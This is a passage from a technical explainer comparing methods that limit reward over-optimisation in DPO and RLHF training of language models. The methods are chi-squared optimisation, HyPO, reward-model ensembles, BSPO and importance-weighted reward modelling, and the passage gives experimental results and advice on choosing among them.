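| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the two methods are indistinguishable. The new method loses far less at poor settings, though it still lost 8 points with four passes at β = 0.05. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, because the same β multiplies two divergences instead of one. A developer who already tunes β and stops DPO early should expect little improvement.

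The method adds almost no compute, but its caution limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. At the exact optimum, no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under the reference policy, which is 21 times for R = 1 and β = 0.05. That keeps the policy within about 3 nats of the reference policy, whereas OpenAI's final summarisation policy moved 18 nats. With the same values, an excellent answer that the reference policy gives once in a million samples would appear at most 21 times in a million.

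A simpler remedy is to add a supervised loss to DPO, so that the policy keeps some probability on responses like those in the data. Huang and colleagues prove that the added loss does not give a single-policy guarantee unless the set of policies is convex, which is unrealistic for language models. Even so, in Dai and colleagues' tests, it raised DPO's win rate against the starting model from 65.9% to 70.6%.

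### HyPO

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), from Song and colleagues, adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples to DPO's loss:

L_HyPO = L_DPO + λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

The added penalty discourages drift towards unseen responses, which DPO's loss can fail to penalise. It uses only the two models' probabilities, so the samples need no labels.

HyPO beat DPO on Reddit summaries, with a higher win rate as judged by GPT-4 and a lower KL divergence. It also beat DPO on general chat benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback. Unlike DPO, HyPO requires developers to generate text during training, but they don't need a reward model or a critic (a network that predicts future reward). HyPO adds the same restraint that RL already had, with the same weaknesses.

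### Two kinds of error where data are thin

Where the dataset has few similar responses, a reward model can score a poor response too high or a good one too low. *Pessimism*, the principle behind the chi-squared penalty, means subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward. This protects against overrated responses but pushes the scores of underrated ones even lower.

If a reward model scores 100 unfamiliar responses, each with a true reward of 0, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 2.5. A policy that follows the scores will prefer that response to a familiar one correctly scored at 1. Subtracting two standard deviations from the unfamiliar scores lowers the highest to about 0.5, so the policy will choose the familiar response instead. But if one of the 100 has a true reward of 2, its adjusted score will be around 0, and the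 policy will pass over it too.

Accepting this trade makes sense when no new labels are coming, because training makes overrated responses common, while underrating a response only misses an improvement. The bound for the chi-squared method applies to any comparison policy, including the reference policy, for which C* = 1. With enough data and a suitable β, the tuned policy should therefore be little worse than the reference policy. When fresh labels are available, the argument favours trying unfamiliar responses, since one judgement of such a response can correct either error.

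Even pessimistic methods require preferences that fit a single ranking. When preferences can be cyclic, a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues construct two cases in which the data cover such a policy well, with no coverage ratio above 2, but no algorithm can reliably find one in both cases, even with unlimited pairs. To confirm that a policy is unbeaten, a developer must know how it compares with other policies, which the data may not cover.

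### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from disagreement. Developers train several reward models on the same labels, with different random seeds, and combine their scores in one of two common ways:

worst case: r(x, y) = the lowest of the scores

uncertainty-weighted: r(x, y) = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

If four models score a response at 5, 4, 2 and 1, the worst-case score is 1. The mean is 3 and the variance is 2.5, so the weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 3 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75. If all four models wrongly give the response a 5, both rules leave it at 5.

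Shared errors of this kind are likely where there is little data, because the models start from the same network and lack the same examples. Dai and colleagues trained ensembles of four models and found that they reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Under the uncertainty-weighted rule, responses grew almost to the maximum length, as they did under ordinary RL. If all four models overrate long answers, the variance between their scores does not reveal the error.

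The worst-case rule was steadier. With GPT-4o as the judge, its policy beat the starting model in 53.2% of comparisons after 79 training steps and 51.8% after 158, while ordinary RL fell below 50%. The worst-case rule has no coefficient to tune, but a good response gets a low score if even one reward model underrates it. Either rule multiplies the compute needed to train and run the reward model by the number of models in the ensemble.

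### Behaviour-supported policy optimisation

In Dai and colleagues' experiments, proxy reward models were less accurate on responses containing tokens that the preference data did not support. Their training method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), steers the policy away from such tokens.

During RL, a critic predicts the final reward from each unfinished response, and the policy makes a token more likely if it leads to a higher prediction than average. BSPO changes what the critic learns, using the reward model's own estimate of how likely each token is under the preference data:

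- If the latest token's estimated probability is above 0.0001, the critic's target is the usual one.
- If the probability is lower, the target is a fixed value below any real reward. In the main experiments it was −15.

The policy then learns to avoid unsupported tokens because the critic predicts a very bad outcome after them. Once it stops producing them, the values of supported tokens are the same as in ordinary RL. A KL penalty, by contrast, changes the objective for every response whose probability differs from the reference policy's, including those the reward model scores well. The paper proves that BSPO improves the policy at each step until it reaches the best one that uses only supported tokens, assuming exact values and exact knowledge of which tokens the data support.

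In experiments, BSPO reached the highest gold reward with each of three proxy models, and unsupported tokens stayed rare in the policy's output throughout. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate against the starting model rose from 57.5% after 79 steps to 61.5% after 158. Results hardly changed when the fixed value ranged from −10 to −25. Thresholds between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ worked well, but 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ slowed improvement.

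BSPO adds negligible computation because the reward model outputs both the score and the token probabilities. It needs only the text of the labelled responses, so it suits datasets where the models that wrote the responses are unknown. However, it needs a critic, which some popular RL algorithms such as GRPO don't use.

The method can miss a new claim that is false if the words in it are familiar. Every token in "The total is 81" may be supported even when the total is wrong. A correct but unusual name may fall below the threshold, and the critic then gives it the lowest possible value. Dai and colleagues also point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

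### Importance-weighted reward modelling

The methods above keep the policy near the data. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) instead try to adapt the reward model to the policy as the policy changes, using the existing labels.

Giving more weight to labelled pairs that resemble the policy's current outputs helps if the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose annotators prefer longer summaries up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can learn only one trend. If most labelled summaries are under 100 words, it learns that longer is better. Once the policy writes 120-word summaries, a developer could correct this by giving more weight to the few labelled pairs of about that length, from which the reward model would learn that shorter is better. Given enough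 data, a reward model flexible enough to learn both trends would not need the weights. Weighting also cannot help if the dataset has no long summaries.

The correct weight for a pair is the product of two probability ratios:

w = [π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] × [π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)]

Multiplying each pair's loss by w gives, on average, the reward model's loss on pairs generated by the current policy. This requires that the reference policy generated the data, or at least that the probability of every labelled response is known.

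Training proceeds in stages. Developers first fit a reward model as usual and run RL for 100,000 samples. They then compute the weights from the new policy, refit the reward model on the old labels, reset the critic, and make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty. The table shows win rates against each dataset's reference answers, according to the same 8-billion-parameter gold model that supplied the labels.

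| Task and policy | Ordinary RL | Two stages | Three stages | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% | 43.7% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 76.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% | 64.8% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% | 70.3% |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% | 12.4% |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% | 67.6% |

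Only the first row averages several runs. The gains on summaries are large and consistent, while those on chat are only a few points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries was 57.0% with ordinary RL and 70.4% after three stages. Three stages took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, 19% longer than ordinary RL.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

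Exact weights are unusable for text because they vary so much that the effective sample size collapses, and the paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise each weight to the power 0.001 and replace the denominator with a mixture of 90% old distribution and 10% new, which caps the ratio at 10.

After both steps, the weights are nearly equal. The largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or 1.002, and a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the new policy still has a weight of 0.90. The paper describes the exponent as roughly taking a geometric mean over tokens in the chat task, but a geometric mean over a pair of 106-token responses would need an exponent of about 0.005, not 0.001.

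Larger exponents make the weights matter more. At 0.03, the pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely would have a weight of 0.05. But larger exponents did not improve the results. Without the mixture, win rates were 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03, each from a single run.

An ablation on summaries, also with one run per version, tested other parts of the method separately.

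| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 59.6% |
| With the critic reset | 60.0% |
| With the KL reference moved to the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points without changing the reward model. The other 4.2 points are not much more than the noise between runs. In the main experiment, win rates had a standard deviation across runs of 2.7 points for ordinary RL and 1.7 for the full method, so a difference between two single runs would typically vary by about 3 points.

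Refitting the reward model could help even with equal weights. A second model trained on the same labels makes somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first loses part of its advantage. The paper doesn't include the experiment that would settle this, which is to refit the reward model at each stage with every weight set to 1. Because the weights are nearly equal, that run would probably do about as well as the full method. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for training in stages than for reweighting.

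Most of the gain came from loosening the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference. Moving the reference lets the policy move further from the labelled data, which helped here because the original penalty held the policy back while the gold reward was still rising. A lower β improved ordinary RL too, though no value that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched the full method. They kept β = 0.05 in the main comparison even though 0.03 later proved better for ordinary RL, so the comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage. With a reward model that fails sooner, moving the reference could do harm, as it did in simulations of iterated training where each round continued from the last policy.

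### Choosing a method

No published experiment compares all these methods. A developer should first try several values of β and several stopping points with the method already in use, because this needs no new code and some reported advantages of other methods shrink against a well-tuned baseline. A few hundred human judgements are enough for a rough comparison, even when collecting a full training set isn't feasible.

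| Situation | Method to try | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO gets worse with longer training or a small β | Chi-squared preference optimisation | Good but rare responses stay rare |
| DPO drifts towards responses unlike any in the pairs | HyPO | Sampling during training |
| RL exploits the quirks of a single reward model | Worst-case ensemble | Several reward models, which may share errors |
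| RL produces unfamiliar wording, or the data come from unknown models | BSPO | Needs a critic, and familiar wording can still be wrong |
| Quality is still rising when the KL penalty stops further change | A lower β, or a moved KL reference with a refitted reward model | The policy moves further from the data |

Importance weights are worth trying when the reward model is small, the shift is modest and the developer has the source probabilities. Any test of them should include a run with equal weights.

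None of these methods supplies information about responses that nobody judged. If no labelled pair shows whether annotators like a closing "Thanks!", a method that uses only the dataset can keep the ending rare or let it become common, but it provides no way to learn which the annotators would have preferred.
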